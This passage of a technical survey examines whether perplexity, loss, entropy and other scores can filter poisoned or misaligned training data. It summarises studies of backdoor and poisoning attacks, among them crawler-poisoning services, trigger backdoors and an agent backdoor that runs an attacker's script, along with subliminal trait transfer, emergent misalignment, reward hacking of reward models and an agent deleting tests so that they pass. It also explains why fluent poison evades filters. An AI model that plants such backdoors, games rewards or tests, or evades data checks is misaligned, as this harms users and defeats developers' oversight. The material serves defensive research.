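This method favours examples whose recorded label has a low probability under the model. One candidate repeats the name three times and has a 0.22 probability of being positive, so its loss is 1.51. A plainly favourable sentence with a probability of 0.92 has a loss of only 0.08, but it should teach the model less about the trigger. An attacker who uses this method therefore gets more effective poison, but with a higher initial loss. Wan and colleagues also found that training for more epochs made the poison more effective. The loss on the poisoned examples should fall as the model learns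 to give the attacker's label, so a filter that removes high-loss examples has to be applied early in training.

Some poisoned examples may never have a high loss. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes an attack that trains a model to refuse requests on chosen topics. The attack poisoned 1% of 10,000 fine-tuning examples. Discarding the half with the highest loss removed 48% of the poisoned examples, about as many as random deletion would have removed. The paper suggests this happened because the model had already learned to refuse during safety training, so the poisoned refusals did not produce an especially high loss.

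### Filtering in the opposite direction

An AUROC near 0 is as informative as one near 1 if the developer knows to reverse the score. Wu and colleagues suggest that filtering in the opposite direction may help detect their poison. Reversing the perplexity score would change the three AUROCs to 0.586, 0.902 and 0.916. By the bell-curve conversion used earlier for OOD detectors, a filter that discards the most predictable 5% of clean inputs would then catch roughly 9% of the MMLU poison, 57% of the TweetEval poison and 62% of the FalseReject poison.

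In the earlier example of a million documents with 1,000 bad ones, a filter that caught 57% of the bad documents would remove 570 of them, along with 49,950 clean ones. The clean documents removed would include well-edited prose and standard explanations, which developers usually want. ActivePrune, for example, keeps low-perplexity text by design.

A single threshold would also fail across different kinds of text. Wu and colleagues ranked the examples separately within each task, but in a mixed pool, the reversed filter would discard many clean MMLU questions (median perplexity 24.65) before it reached most of the poisoned TweetEval inputs (median 59.01). The filter would also be much less effective if a model had written the clean data, because the poison would no longer be unusually fluent by comparison.

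Reversing the loss score gives much higher AUROCs of 0.971, 1.000 and 1.000. A developer could train a temporary model on the suspect data, discard the examples with the lowest loss and then train the real model on the rest. This is practical for a small fine-tuning set but would roughly double the compute needed for pretraining.

The near-perfect figures come from fairly small and favourable comparisons. The FalseReject training set contains 266 poisoned examples, and a comparison with 266 clean ones can't reliably measure false-alarm rates much below 1%. The clean examples on sensitive subjects all have helpful responses, but a normal assistant's training data also include proper refusals of harmful requests. Those refusals are likely to be as formulaic as the planted ones, so the reversed filter could remove them too. Wu and colleagues also ran each configuration only once.

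The direction of the difference isn't dependable either. In the experiment in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, discarding the half with the lowest loss would have removed 52% of the poison, again close to chance. A filter that discards low-loss examples also keeps randomly mislabelled ones, which tend to have high loss. Removing both poisoned and mislabelled examples would mean discarding from both ends of the ranking and losing good data at each.

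### Poison that does surprise a language model

Perplexity works better against triggers that make no sense in context. Early backdoor attacks on text often inserted meaningless tokens such as "cf" or "bb". *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced a defence against such triggers. The defence deletes each word in turn and measures the change in perplexity. If deleting a word makes the rest of the text much more predictable, the defence removes that word as a likely trigger. The 2021 conference version reports that the method was effective against five backdoor attacks on two types of classifier.

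ONION normally cleans the inputs to a trained model, but the same calculation can score training data. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) notes that ONION does poorly when the trigger is a sentence structure, because removing any single word doesn't change the perplexity much.

Long documents cause another problem because a single word has less effect on their perplexity. Suppose a trigger word has a probability of one in ten thousand and the rest of the text has a perplexity of 20. Deleting the trigger lowers the perplexity from about 27 to 20 in a 20-token text, but only from 20.5 to 20 in a 250-token review. This is a likely reason *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) found that ONION could not defend against attacks on IMDB film reviews. ONION also takes longer on long texts because it needs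 a new prediction for every deleted word.

Averaging over a few tokens at a time can reveal a strange passage that a whole-document average would hide. In the earlier example of a 200-token document, five improbable tokens raised the overall perplexity only from 20 to about 23. If those five tokens are close together, a seven-token window containing all of them has a perplexity of about 1,700. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) tested this type of detector on poison inserted at random positions in other texts. The detector was 86.8% accurate and falsely flagged about 10% of clean samples, but it caught far less of the poison when the attacker wrapped each insertion in text that made it blend in.

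*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) uses poisoned passages that look abnormal throughout. It describes a method meant to help the owner of a dataset prove that somebody has trained a language model on it. The poison makes a model give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appears in the training data. An optimisation procedure searches for tokens that would change the model's parameters in nearly the same way as the secret prompt and response, without requiring the tokens to form sentences. The published sample is a jumble of word fragments, names and stray tabs, in which the word "fulfil" keeps recurring.

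A quality classifier rated all of these poisoned passages as low quality, and Bouaziz and colleagues say that either this classifier or a perplexity threshold could easily filter them out. The classifier result is clear, but the perplexity result is harder to interpret. They report a perplexity of 8.6 ± 1.3 and give no figure for clean text. That would be surprisingly low for a jumble of tokens. If 8.6 is actually the average loss, the perplexity would be about 5,400, which fits the sample better.

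The table sets out what the mechanism and these experiments suggest for different kinds of poison, compared with ordinary web text.

| Poison | Expected effect on perplexity |
|---|---|
| Meaningless word in a short text | Clear rise |
| Meaningless word in a long document | Very small rise in the average, larger in a short window |
| Tokens chosen by optimisation, with no requirement of fluency | Large rise |
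| Fluent passage inserted abruptly | Possible rise where it begins |
| Ordinary words in an odd phrase, such as "a proper Tuesday film" | Small rise at most |
| Correctly labelled, naturally written example | Little or none |
| Repeated or templated text | Fall |
| Fluent text written by a language model | Usually a fall |

Attackers don't need triggers that clearly raise perplexity. When Wu and colleagues compared triggers on MMLU, using the topic of AI as the trigger produced the attacker's answer on 99.2% of triggered questions, without any strange tokens. Rare-word triggers are also the easiest to lose by accident. When three language models paraphrased the poisoned questions, they removed every rare token but kept the bracketed letters in all cases and the AI topic in at least 99.6%. Even if the text isn't paraphrased, rare words are caught this way only if the pipeline includes a perplexity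 filter. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a rare-word trigger lowered the survival of planted reviews by 3.4 percentage points, entirely because of a perplexity filter that published pipelines leave out.

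## Studies of crawled web text and working data filters

Published pipelines that turn web pages into training data mostly rely on rules about a document's form, and some add a classifier that rates its quality. Two studies from 2026 ran planted text through copies of these pipelines and counted how much of it remained. The filters mostly treated it much like ordinary text of the same kind.

### From web crawl to training set

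Most text pipelines start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that grows by roughly one crawl a month. The usual stages are as follows, though the order varies:

1. Extract the main text of each page, leaving out menus and HTML tags.
2. Identify the language and discard pages in unwanted ones.
3. Apply rules about form, such as limits on length, repetition and the share of symbols.
4. Remove near-copies of other documents.
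5. In some pipelines, score each remaining document with a learned quality classifier and keep those above a threshold.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* reproduces four published pipelines, three for text and one for code. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used a fifth, which produced the web text in Dolma 3, an open training corpus.

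| Pipeline | Rules about form | Learned quality classifier | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Line rules (such as final punctuation), blocked words | No | No |
| FineWeb | Rules from C4 and the Gopher language model, plus its own | No (a variant, FineWeb-Edu, adds one) | No |
| DCLM-baseline | Rules from an earlier corpus, RefinedWeb | Yes | No |
| Dolma 3 (web text) | Length, symbols, repetition, blocked addresses | Yes, with a threshold for each topic | No |
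| StarCoder2 (code) | Long lines, too few letters and digits, machine-generated files | No | No |

As the two papers describe them, none of the five pipelines uses perplexity or another uncertainty score to judge documents. The idea is not new, though. *Anti-AI in the Wild* runs a perplexity test, for which it cites CCNet, an older system for extracting text from web crawls.

A quality score measures something different from an uncertainty score, though the two are easily confused because both come from a model and need a threshold. Suppose a classifier gives three documents probabilities of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01 of being good. A quality filter keeps the first and discards the last, but both have an entropy of 0.06 because their probabilities are equally far from 0.5. Only the middle document, with an entropy of 0.69, counts as uncertain. Perplexity measures how predictable the wording is, not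 how good the document is.

Language identification comes closer to filtering by uncertainty. Dolma 3 keeps a page only if a classifier gives English a probability above 0.65. This removes both pages clearly in French and pages whose language the classifier can't determine.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain is a web service that generates text and code containing deliberate errors. Website operators who object to AI training can configure their servers to forward crawlers' requests to it, so crawlers receive its output instead of a real page. Most of the text resembles technical documentation, with some news. One sample reports on a baseball game involving the Fort Worth Astros, a team that doesn't exist. The service generates new text for every request, which makes deduplication nearly useless. Common Crawl captured its feed 14 times in the first half of 2026 and stored 14 different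 documents.

For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, researchers collected 2,000 responses from the live service in August 2026. They classified 968 as text and 1,003 as code, and excluded 29 that were mixed or unreadable. Three annotators then checked a sample of 322 for false facts, broken logic, and nonexistent or misused programming functions, and found at least one of these defects in 68% of the sample.

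The researchers ran each filter separately, then ran each complete pipeline with its own extraction tools, thresholds and order of stages. For comparison, they used unfiltered Common Crawl pages, text already in FineWeb, and real technical documentation of similar length. The table gives the percentage of documents that passed each complete text pipeline.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
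| Poison Fountain | 13.0 | 50.8 | 0.1 |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3 | 55.3 | 0.2 |
| Unfiltered crawl, all languages | 8.7 | 15.3 | 0.2 |
| Text already in FineWeb | 84.8 | 79.6 | 1.2 |

Poison Fountain text passed the FineWeb and C4 filters at a higher rate than the unfiltered crawl, but only because most of the crawl isn't in English. Of the crawled pages that passed language identification, 33.2% survived FineWeb and 46.8% survived C4. FineWeb removed a larger share of the poison than of ordinary English pages, while C4 removed a slightly smaller share.

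FineWeb removed more Poison Fountain text than C4 did, mostly for reasons unrelated to the errors in the text. A single Gopher rule, which requires most words to contain a letter, accounted for 97.2% of FineWeb's removals of this text. Documentation full of numbers and symbols often breaks the rule, whether or not it is correct, and FineWeb removed almost all the real documentation too. C4 doesn't apply the rule, which probably explains why it kept half the Poison Fountain text. Of the 27 audited text documents that FineWeb kept, 23 contained defects. This is a somewhat higher share than before filtering, but the sample is too small to show that filtering raised it.

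The DCLM-baseline pipeline rejected nearly all of the Poison Fountain text, but it also rejected nearly everything else, including 98.8% of the text already in FineWeb. Its quality classifier offered little protection by itself. When the researchers applied only the classifier, 42.6% of Poison Fountain text scored above the threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the unfiltered crawl. Earlier stages removed most of the poison. Someone who wrote the same errors into ordinary paragraphs could avoid the rule about letters, and the classifier might then be the main obstacle.

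The results for code were worse. StarCoder2's filter kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered files from GitHub. About two-thirds of the audited code was defective both before and after filtering. StarCoder2 takes its data from code repositories rather than web pages, so this result shows what would happen if somebody uploaded Poison Fountain code to a repository.

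### Perplexity tested outside the pipelines

Selecting text for low perplexity would have favoured Poison Fountain over FineWeb. Poison Fountain's text had a median perplexity of 31 under DistilGPT2, a small language model, compared with 42 for FineWeb's. It was also more predictable under two larger models. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in their poisoned inputs.

Perplexity worked much better on the output of Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Nepenthes builds sentences from short word sequences in existing texts, so neighbouring words fit together but the whole makes no sense. A perplexity filter rejected about 99% of these pages, while the FineWeb pipeline let through 5.6% to 6.7%. One Nepenthes page ended up in the released FineWeb dataset, after FineWeb's language filter identified it as English with a confidence of 0.985.

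This result depends on extracting the text from each page before scoring it. HTML tags are highly predictable, and when the researchers left them in, 68.1% of the Nepenthes pages generated from books passed the perplexity filter, compared with 1.2% when the tags were removed.

Nonsense can very easily satisfy rules about form. The researchers rebuilt another crawler trap, filled it with similar generated text and changed one feature of its pages at a time. FineWeb's filters kept 91.9% of the pages when the punctuation was normal, but only 16.4% when paragraphs had no punctuation at the end. Judging by the Nepenthes result, a perplexity filter would probably have rejected many of these pages in either format.

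These tests don't show how much a perplexity filter would add to a complete pipeline, because the researchers never ran one as an extra stage. Of the Nepenthes pages generated from web text, 6.7% survived FineWeb and 1.1% passed the perplexity filter. Between zero and 1.1% could pass both, depending on how many of the same pages passed each. The researchers also didn't train a model on any of the surviving text, so the benefit of removing more of it is unknown.

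The researchers tested three published attacks known to change models' behaviour, comparing each poisoned document with its clean original. Survival rates differed by at most 6.4 percentage points. The perplexity filter lowered the survival rate of film reviews with a rare-word trigger by 3.4 points, but these reviews survived the complete pipelines as often as their originals.

Another attack, SUDO, trains an assistant to comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. After a sequence of filters that included perplexity, the survival rate of its poisoned examples was 4.6 percentage points higher than that of the clean ones. One reason is that the Gopher rules reject very short documents, and the attack replaces brief refusals with longer, fluent answers. With misaligned data of this kind, quality filtering can favour examples of the behaviour that the developer wants to prevent.

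### Comments on other people's pages

An attacker doesn't need a website to get text into a crawl. Graf and colleagues estimated how much could enter through comments on existing pages, by multiplying three shares:

Share of pages poisoned = share with comments × share of comments that survive extraction × share of those pages that survive filtering

= 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% = 0.13%

They obtained the first number by searching 181,857 pages from Common Crawl for comment sections. To avoid spamming real websites, they simulated posting by replacing existing comments in the stored pages with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. They then extracted the text and applied the Dolma 3 filters. The rules about form passed 28.8% of the pages, the English filters passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of what remained.

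An inclusion rate of 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. The rate assumes that the attacker can post on every page with comments. In a separate count, only about 23% of such pages had forms that accepted comments without an account. If those pages pass the filters as often as the others, the estimate falls to about 0.03%. Spam protection that isn't visible in the stored page would lower it further, and another pipeline could give a different result.

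The planted comments had little effect on filtering. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the altered pages, a difference that Graf and colleagues don't consider significant. They also had a language model revise the comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but the pass rate didn't improve significantly. The filters evaluate whole documents, so the surrounding page probably matters much more than the comment. In one test, a page with a comment claiming that gravity doesn't exist in Australia received a quality score nearly 300 times the threshold for its topic.

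Average perplexity would have the same weakness, because a short comment barely changes a long page's average. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments during extraction or filtering them separately, and either would avoid this problem.

### Why a few hundred documents can matter

These survival rates are more worrying because an attacker may not need to control a fixed share of a huge dataset. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, at least for a simple backdoor. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more data, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and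 several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. A filter would have to find them among hundreds of millions of documents, so even a low false-alarm rate would produce far more wrong flags than correct ones.

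But this poison should be unusually easy for a perplexity filter to catch, because a language model can't predict random tokens. Souly and colleagues didn't test any filters. Graf and colleagues tested a different kind of processing, in which a language model rewrites web pages in better English. Garbled answers survived rewriting in 1.2% of documents, while fluent claims that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3%.

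Souly and colleagues found that the absolute number of poisoned examples also matters for behaviours other than producing gibberish. They fine-tuned a model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They did not establish that 250 documents would be enough to produce such behaviour in pretraining, or that their pretraining backdoors would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, describes the behaviours as low-stakes.

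If the absolute number of poisoned documents matters, an attacker can make up for those a filter removes by publishing more. At Poison Fountain's 13.0% survival rate in FineWeb, getting 250 documents through would take about 1,900 attempts. With Graf and colleagues' figures, it would take about 6,300 successful comments on pages that a later crawl collects, assuming that a short comment works as well as a whole poisoned document. Adding a perplexity filter that caught 90% of the remaining poison would multiply either number by ten, but one that caught only 5%, the average for flagging at random, would hardly change it.

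### Pretraining poison in an agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026) tested whether a more harmful backdoor could survive later training. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb text, 0.1% of which was poison. They then trained the models, on clean data only, to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server.

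The most effective poison was a set of ordinary-looking technical documents, such as notes on a software change, that stated the rule. Its trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally in a user's request. After all the later training, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of triggered prompts, which implies an average success rate of at least 8% per attempt. It never issued the command on ordinary requests without the trigger. When the poison consisted of example conversations instead, the share of triggered prompts that produced the command at least once in 32 attempts was only 3.2%.

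Larger models were more vulnerable in this experiment. Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they planted brand preferences, also at 0.1% of the training tokens. After clean fine-tuning, the shift towards the planted preference fell from 18.6 to 7.4 points in their smallest model (65 million parameters) and from 19.0 to 2.6 in their largest (1.3 billion). One possible reason is that their poison consisted of questions and answers, which resemble the example conversations that also worked poorly for Hu and colleagues. The planted behaviours also differed greatly, so neither result settles whether persistence generally increases with model size.

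The 92.7% result also took roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, at a rate of 0.1%, which is far more than a few hundred. Hu and colleagues tried smaller amounts only with a rare trigger, a string of ten unusual punctuation marks. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts when the trigger was present and on none when it was absent. This was a single training run, and a run with twenty times as much poison gave only 0.8%, so the exact rates are unreliable. The experiments also covered only one fixed command, on models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

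Hu and colleagues added their poison after FineWeb's filters had run, so they didn't measure how much of it the filters would have removed. They expect anomaly filters to find little to flag when a fluent document states the rule and the trigger is an ordinary path. The rare punctuation trigger should be easier to detect, at least with a score computed over short passages, but it was also much less effective, at 10.5% with the full amount of poison.

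## Text and action records written by AI systems

Developers often fine-tune language models on text that other language models wrote. They can use uncertainty scores to choose among such texts, but published studies either report small gains over random selection or don't measure them. The scores are also less useful as a safety check when the writer and the scorer are similar models, because little of the text gets a high uncertainty score, regardless of what a model would learn from it.

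### From model output to training data

In the simplest case, a developer sends prompts to one model, the teacher, and fine-tunes another, the student, to reproduce the teacher's answers. A selection loop like LEAD can rank those answers by the student's loss.

To produce preference data, a model writes several responses to the same prompt, and a person or a judge model marks the better of two. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on these pairs by making the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. Some developers instead use the pairs to train a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a response, and then train the assistant to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

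An agent's action record contains a task, the commands the agent issued and the output the computer returned. A student model trained on these records usually learns to produce only the commands.

*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) used entropy to select training records for Jupiter-N, a fine-tuned version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super. The pool held 226,000 records of AI agents working on maths, programming and software engineering tasks through a command line. For each record, Nemotron generated 32 tokens from the system message and opening request. Drayson computed the entropy over the 20 most probable tokens at each position, averaged it across positions, and added the 30,000 records with the highest averages to the training set.

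Jupiter-N solved 29 of 55 command-line tasks (52.7%) in the Terminal Bench 2 benchmark, compared with 24 (43.6%) for Nemotron. Drayson credits the entropy selection, but the training mixture also contained eight other datasets, and he didn't train a comparison model on 30,000 random records, which might have helped just as much.

The score also doesn't depend on the recorded commands, only on the opening messages and Nemotron's continuation. If two records open with the same request to repair a program that fails its tests, they get the same score even if one agent repairs the program and the other deletes the tests. Drayson didn't filter by success either, and he notes that unfamiliar tasks are more likely to produce failures, so the selection may contain more failed attempts than a random sample.

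### Selecting preference pairs

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared uncertainty-based selection of preference pairs with random selection. They estimated the uncertainty of each prompt by sampling M responses from the current model:

Entropy of a prompt ≈ −(1/M) Σ ln p(response | prompt)

As written, this estimate rises with response length. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, a 100-token response contributes 69 to the sum and a 200-token response contributes 139.

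Their method kept the prompts with the highest entropy and then chose the pairs of responses whose implicit rewards differed most. The implicit reward measures how much more probable a response has become during training:

Implicit reward = β × [ln p(response, current model) − ln p(response, starting model)]

Here β is a constant that the developer sets. If the rewards of two responses differ by 2, the model in effect gives the higher-reward response an 88% chance of being better. If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. Oh and colleagues' second step therefore favours pairs that the model can already rank. *CoAct* (2026) describes an opposite rule, called preference certainty, which selects the pairs closest to 50% for labelling.

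Oh and colleagues ran experiments on harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. Active selection did not consistently increase how often a judge preferred the trained model's responses, and each round took about 20 times as long. They suggest that the responses are already in-distribution because the current model wrote them, so training on a random pair helps about as much as training on a selected one.

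Selection seemed to stabilise one fragile model, Gemma-2B. Harmlessness training on random pairs lowered its average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 or 12.4 points, depending on the judge, because some runs collapsed. With selected pairs, the average changed by less than half a point.

*ActiveDPO* (2025) uses the model's gradients to estimate its uncertainty about a preference, then selects the most uncertain pairs for people to label. (A gradient is the direction in which training on an example would push the model's parameters.) *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) measures difficulty by the difference in implicit reward, and reports better results than an earlier selection method for preference data.

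### Reward models that make the same mistake

Disagreement between reward models can be a sign of reward hacking, in which a response exploits an error in one of them. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. The reward models were about equally accurate on familiar comparisons, but when two from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 new responses, they ranked different ones highest more than half the time.

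One way to use this disagreement is to subtract the standard deviation of the rewards from their mean. The rewards in this table are invented.

| Response | Five rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic answer | 2.0, 0, −0.5, −0.5, −1.0 | 0 | 1.05 | −1.05 |
| Padded list | 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.06 | 1.44 |

The ensemble flags the off-topic answer because only one of its five members gives it a high reward. But it gives the padded list a high reward because all five members overrate lists. The tractor example has the same problem, with class probabilities instead of rewards.

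Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models chose better summaries than a single model, but still shared some errors. When reward models chose the best of many candidate summaries of Reddit posts, a single model's choice beat the starting model's summary 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. But some errors survived even with separate pretraining. In one preference dataset, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses used a list format, yet after training against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's responses did. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training can move responses into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

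*UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles resisted reward hacking better when each member had its own small set of added parameters than when members differed only in a final linear layer. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used several language models to judge answers to school maths problems. Late in training, the combined reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

### Why a related model's text looks familiar

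Planted text from a language model often has lower perplexity than human text, as the poisoning experiments showed. A standard identity explains why, and why content matters so little. For text that a writer model samples from its own probabilities,

Scorer's average loss per token = writer's entropy + divergence of the scorer from the writer

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly the scorer's probabilities fit the writer's. It is zero if the two models make identical predictions.

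Suppose an assistant's entropy is 0.70 nats per token, so it would give its own text a perplexity of 2.01. Someone then fine-tunes it to behave badly, which leaves its entropy unchanged but adds a divergence of 0.02 nats per token from the original model. The original model would give the new text a perplexity of 2.05. Human text with a loss of 2.5 nats per token would have a perplexity of 12.2, so a filter that discards high-perplexity text would remove much human writing before it removed the bad assistant's text.

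The trace of the bad behaviour is in the 0.02 difference between the scorer's loss and the writer's, which a developer who has the writer model can calculate. Perplexity alone combines this difference with a much larger number that depends on style and subject.

### A trait hidden in number sequences

Cloud and colleagues reported an extreme case, subliminal learning, in 2025. A teacher model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that misaligned teachers also passed on their misalignment through numbers, code and written reasoning, even after the data was filtered to remove signs of the trait. Cloud and colleagues saw the transfer only when teacher and student shared a base model.

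Researchers dispute how general subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) lists successful transfers in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two smaller open models, but its title attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, repeated the animal experiment with three open models. They discarded every completion that broke the required number format, including any that named the animal, but many of the students still acquired the preference. They also describe earlier work on teachers that have different favourite animals and always write their most probable next token. The datasets these teachers produce are almost identical and differ only at scattered "divergence tokens". Leaving these tokens out of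 the training loss largely prevents the preference from transferring.

A teacher's preference for dogs would barely change an uncertainty score on the number sequences it generates. Divergence tokens made up about 10% of the data. Suppose a scorer's loss on each of them is 0.2 higher for a dog-loving teacher than for a neutral one. The average loss then rises by 0.02, which increases perplexity by 2%, far less than the ordinary variation between number sequences. Per-token entropy might locate the signal somewhat better, because a slight preference most easily changes the output where two numbers are almost equally probable. But the same positions would have high entropy in a neutral teacher's data. Weckbecker and colleagues didn't test either score.

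Training data attribution estimates how much each example contributed to a particular behaviour. The most consistent attribution method tested, EK-FAC, compares the gradient of each training example with the gradient of the unwanted behaviour, adjusting for how sensitive the model is to different parameter changes. On a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the highest-scoring 30% of sequences were enough to pass on the full preference for dogs. It separated the elephant data much less well. For three of the nine combinations of model and animal, its scores for whole sequences had no statistically detectable effect.

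Scoring and removing single tokens worked more reliably, but usually not as well as using divergence tokens. Finding divergence tokens requires several teachers with different preferences, which a developer who downloads a dataset won't have.

Subliminal transfer doesn't require text from the teacher. Askin and colleagues had the student write its own responses, and a misaligned teacher supplied only the probabilities it assigned to the student's tokens. The student still became misaligned, more strongly than when it trained on the teacher's text. No text is more familiar to the student than its own, and the harmful information is in the teacher's probabilities, which a filter on the text doesn't examine.

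### Bad advice and the loss on it

In emergent misalignment, training on visibly flawed data about one subject causes harmful behavior well outside that subject. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned on insecure code gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, including support for AI dominance and extremist politics. Later work found the same effect in models fine-tuned on bad medical and financial advice.

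In a control from that study, models did not become broadly misaligned when the training data said that the insecure code was for educational purposes, according to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026). If the code is the same with and without that statement, its perplexity alone can't separate the two datasets. The loss on the code given the request might, because a security flaw is easier to predict after a request for one. But a flaw can be a few tokens in a long program, so averaging the loss over the whole program would dilute its effect.

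Paulo and colleagues ran a rare direct test of loss on misaligned data. They fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then had a judge model rate its answers to 44 questions on other topics. The judge rated about 45% of the answers as misaligned, compared with fewer than 5% before fine-tuning. They then ranked the training examples by several scores, removed the highest- or lowest-scoring fifth, and trained again.

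| Score used to rank examples | Misaligned answers after removing the highest-scoring fifth | Misaligned answers after removing the lowest-scoring fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal | About 45% | About 45% |
| EK-FAC influence | About 40% | Almost 55% |
| WildGuard harmfulness | No significant change | About 47% |
| Training loss | Little or no useful separation | Little or no useful separation |

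WildGuard is a classifier that judges whether requests and responses are harmful. Loss and example length had little or no predictive value, and this was also true for bad advice about cars and education.

This test used only bad advice, so it shows that loss doesn't identify the most damaging examples, but not whether loss can separate bad advice from good. An aligned model might well have high loss on some of the advice. One of the most influential examples tells a job seeker to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience, which is poor advice but sounds like an ordinary answer.

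### Scores that look for a particular behaviour

Paulo and colleagues also mixed equal amounts of good and bad advice, but they report no result for loss on this mixture. WildGuard separated good advice from bad almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. But removing the fifth of the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced misalignment slightly more than filtering with WildGuard, because the examples EK-FAC removed did more damage. WildGuard would be better for a developer who only wants to discard bad advice, and it doesn't require training a misaligned model first.

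Influence scores depend on the model as well as the data. On the car advice dataset, the rankings from most pairs of different models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.6, and on the other two datasets some correlations were negative. Rankings from two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering worked best with scores from the model that would be trained on the data.

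Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, tested cheaper methods on four datasets that were half benign and half misaligned. The datasets contained political opinions, code, medical advice and solutions to maths problems. Each method starts from a direction v in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". The two simplest scores are:

- Vector filter: v · a(prompt, recorded response)
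- Projection difference: v · [a(prompt, recorded response) − a(prompt, the model's own response)]

The internal activation is a, and its dot product with v measures how far it points along v. Projection difference uses the starting model as a trusted reference. A response scores high if it shows more of the trait than the response the starting model would have written. A fluent and predictable answer can still score high, even though its perplexity is low.

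On 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds and projection difference took 142, compared with 1,161 for ordinary influence functions. At those speeds, a pool of 226,000 similar examples would take about 3.6 hours with the vector filter and 73 hours with influence functions. The two faster methods did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with medical advice and opinions. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the flawed maths solutions, which don't look evil individually, even if training on many of them has some effect on the trait. Concept Influence, which combines the trait direction with gradients, was the most reliable method but took as long as ordinary influence functions.

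Kowal and colleagues also filtered OASST1, a collection of conversations written by people. Fine-tuning on all of its English text raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. They did not compare these methods with perplexity or entropy.

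Unlike uncertainty scores, all these methods require the developer to say what to look for. WildGuard needs a definition of harm, influence functions need examples of the bad behaviour, and the vector methods need a direction for the trait.

### Misaligned agent records

No published experiment seems to have mixed misaligned and acceptable agent records and checked whether an uncertainty score can separate them. The bad-advice experiment is the closest, but it used single answers rather than sequences of actions.

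The entropy of a whole record is easy to define. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) writes it as a sum over steps:

Entropy of a record = Σ [entropy of the action + entropy of the computer's response]

The total entropy of an agent's record includes the entropy of its actions and of the outputs they return, each of which depends on everything earlier in the record. A routine command that returns unpredictable output therefore raises the total, although the agent did nothing unusual. Action entropy may also be high because several commands would work equally well. A wrong command can have low entropy. Suppose an agent takes 50 actions, 49 with an entropy of 0.5 and one, a confident deletion of the tests, with an entropy of 0.05. The average is 0.491, slightly lower than the 0.5 it would have been without the deletion.

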